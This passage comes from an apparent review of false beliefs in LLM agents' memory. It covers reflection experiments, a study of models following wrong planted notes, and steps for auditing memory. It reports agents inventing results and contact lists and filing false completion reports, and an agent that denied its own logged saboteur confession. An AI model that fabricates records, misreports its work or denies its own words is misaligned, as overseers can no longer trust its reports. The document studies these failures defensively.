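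To test whether memory caused the failures, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 environments, wiping the agent's memory before every attempt. The agent solved two on the first attempt, compared with seven and eight trials in the original runs. It failed the other 14 in all ten attempts. They conclude that memory caused the failures in two environments and that the other 14 were too hard for the model.

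The evidence for both conclusions is weaker than it looks. In the original runs, the agent also had no reflections to read on its first attempt, yet it failed, so its success on the first attempt this time must be partly due to chance or some other difference between the runs. The paper's figures for the original runs also conflict. It lists between 2 and 14 trials to solve each environment, but its summary line gives the number solved as zero. If the individual figures are right, the agent had solved ten of the 14 "too hard" tasks in nine trials or fewer, even with its faulty memory.

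Dixit and colleagues then tried giving the agent facts about its failures instead of asking it to diagnose them. A program searched the log for repeated actions and actions that had no effect, and listed them in the prompt for the next reflection. The share of reflections that named the right object rose to 86% (134 of 156), and the average RRR fell from 0.64 to 0.10. But the new prompt also restated the task, which probably explains some of the improvement in naming the object.

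The agent still solved only three of the 16 environments, including one it had failed even with no memory. The task there was to examine a mug under a desk lamp, but the agent had been following a search route from a different room layout. After the program listed the failed action, the agent looked for another lamp and finished the task.

With the newer gpt-4o-mini and the ordinary procedure, all 142 reflections named the right object, but the agent solved only two environments. Its RRR was still 0.53, so a high RRR shows that an agent is repeating itself but doesn't show that its belief is false. In one environment, the newer model also made a new kind of mistake, sending lines from its written plans to the game as commands for nine trials in a row.

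The researchers suspect that false diagnoses are more common when the agent learns only that it failed. On a shopping task with that kind of feedback, 55 of 67 environments were frozen, compared with 4 of 23 programming problems, where a failed test shows what went wrong. But the tasks also differ in many other ways. With the exact test failures extracted for the four frozen programming problems, the agent still solved two. The average RRR fell from 0.59 to 0.44, but only because the agent solved two problems immediately and wrote no reflections for them. On the other two, it repeated itself more than before.

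### How agents use a wrong memory

More recent models also follow wrong memories. In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) gave five models short notes containing plausible but wrong advice for tasks on test websites. The notes mentioned real buttons and links, and the agent could see the notes at every step. The table covers only the runs in which the agent's first action followed the advice. It compares the agent's success on those tasks with and without the note.

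| Model | Followed the advice | Success without the note | Success with the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 63% | 23.4% | 21.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 63% | 38.1% | 30.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 69% | 26.4% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% | 46.3% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 66% | 49.0% | 23.5% |

The models followed the advice about equally often, but the stronger models' performance dropped more because it started higher. Only the drops for Gemini 3 Flash and the larger Qwen model are statistically clear. These 77 tasks were chosen because a memory had changed the outcome for at least one of the Qwen models, so the harm on ordinary tasks is probably smaller.

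With the larger Qwen model, a wrong note that was visible at every step did significantly more damage than one visible only at the first step. This matters because many real agents put the whole memory file into every prompt.

Retrieving only relevant memories doesn't solve the problem. Chen and colleagues also tested memories generated during ordinary use on 684 tasks. These changed the success rate by −1.9 points for the smaller Qwen model and +1.7 for the larger one. With a stricter relevance filter, the changes were −2.3 and −1.7. Such a filter checks only whether a memory is about the right subject, so the invented contact list would have passed.

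### Auditing a memory

Developers can audit an agent's memory at regular intervals and whenever the agent gets stuck. Experiments support some of the following steps, while others are only reasonable practice.

1. **Label each entry as observed, inferred or imagined.** "The form shows eight replies" is an observation, "people are interested" is an inference, and "forty people will come" is imagined. A program should apply the "observed" label when it copies a tool's output, because an agent that can invent a file's hash can also invent a label. None of the experiments described here tested such labels on long-term memory. In the work of Cheng and colleagues, labelling a solution as wrong did not stop it from misleading models, so it is safer to keep imagined results out of the memory altogether.

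2. **Keep a pointer to the source.** Each entry should give the time and the log line, file or webpage that supports it. The audit should open the source and read it, since a check for the file's name alone would have accepted Sonnet's empty mailing list. This is also reasonable practice rather than a tested remedy. It shouldn't depend on the agent's initiative, because Kozobarich found that Village agents can search their own history but make little use of it.

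3. **Re-read the live state before irreversible actions.** An agent's notes can't replace the fresh observation that such actions need under any schedule. There is some experimental support for this from Serval's counting task, where regular reminders of the true count worked better than a single one. That was a simple task with nothing irreversible in it, so the rule for irreversible actions rests mainly on the size of the possible loss.

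4. **Confirm completion outside the agent.** The evidence that an email went out is in the sent folder, and the evidence that an agent read a file is in the transcript. The comparison by NolanSmyth and colleagues shows that such checks find many false reports, though not that they make agents more accurate. A second agent doesn't count as an outside check if it relies on the same information, as Gemini's critic did. Kozobarich gives another example, from Shapira's *Agents of Chaos*, in which two agents took their agreement as confirmation although both had relied on the same possibly compromised sign of identity.

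5. **Watch for repeated diagnoses.** An RRR of 0.5 or more is a cheap warning sign, and in the ALFWorld logs it went with slow progress. Someone then has to compare the repeated reflection with the task and the log, because the rate doesn't show whether it is true. It also misses a false belief that the agent words differently each time. Comparing the object, place and cause named in each reflection would catch more of these.

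6. **Restart from a clean state.** Developers can give a fresh copy of the agent the original task and only the entries that passed the earlier checks, then run both copies several times. If the fresh copy does better, something in the old memory was probably to blame. The memory-wipe test supports this only weakly, with two environments and one run of each. If both copies fail, the cause may be a lack of skill or, as with the TEA, a belief from the model's training.

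A restart works only if the false entry is gone from all summaries, goal lists, shared documents and other agents' notes. Saving the correction with its source, such as "no contact list exists, organiser confirmed on day 73", is also sensible. Otherwise an agent that notices the gap may invent the list again.

Audits can also wrongly discard true entries. In a Village game with secret saboteurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the group chat that it was a saboteur, then denied saying so. Another agent produced the timestamped logs, but Sonnet kept denying it, and some of the other agents could not find the message. The agent that had first noticed the confession apologised for spreading unverified information, although the logs were accurate.
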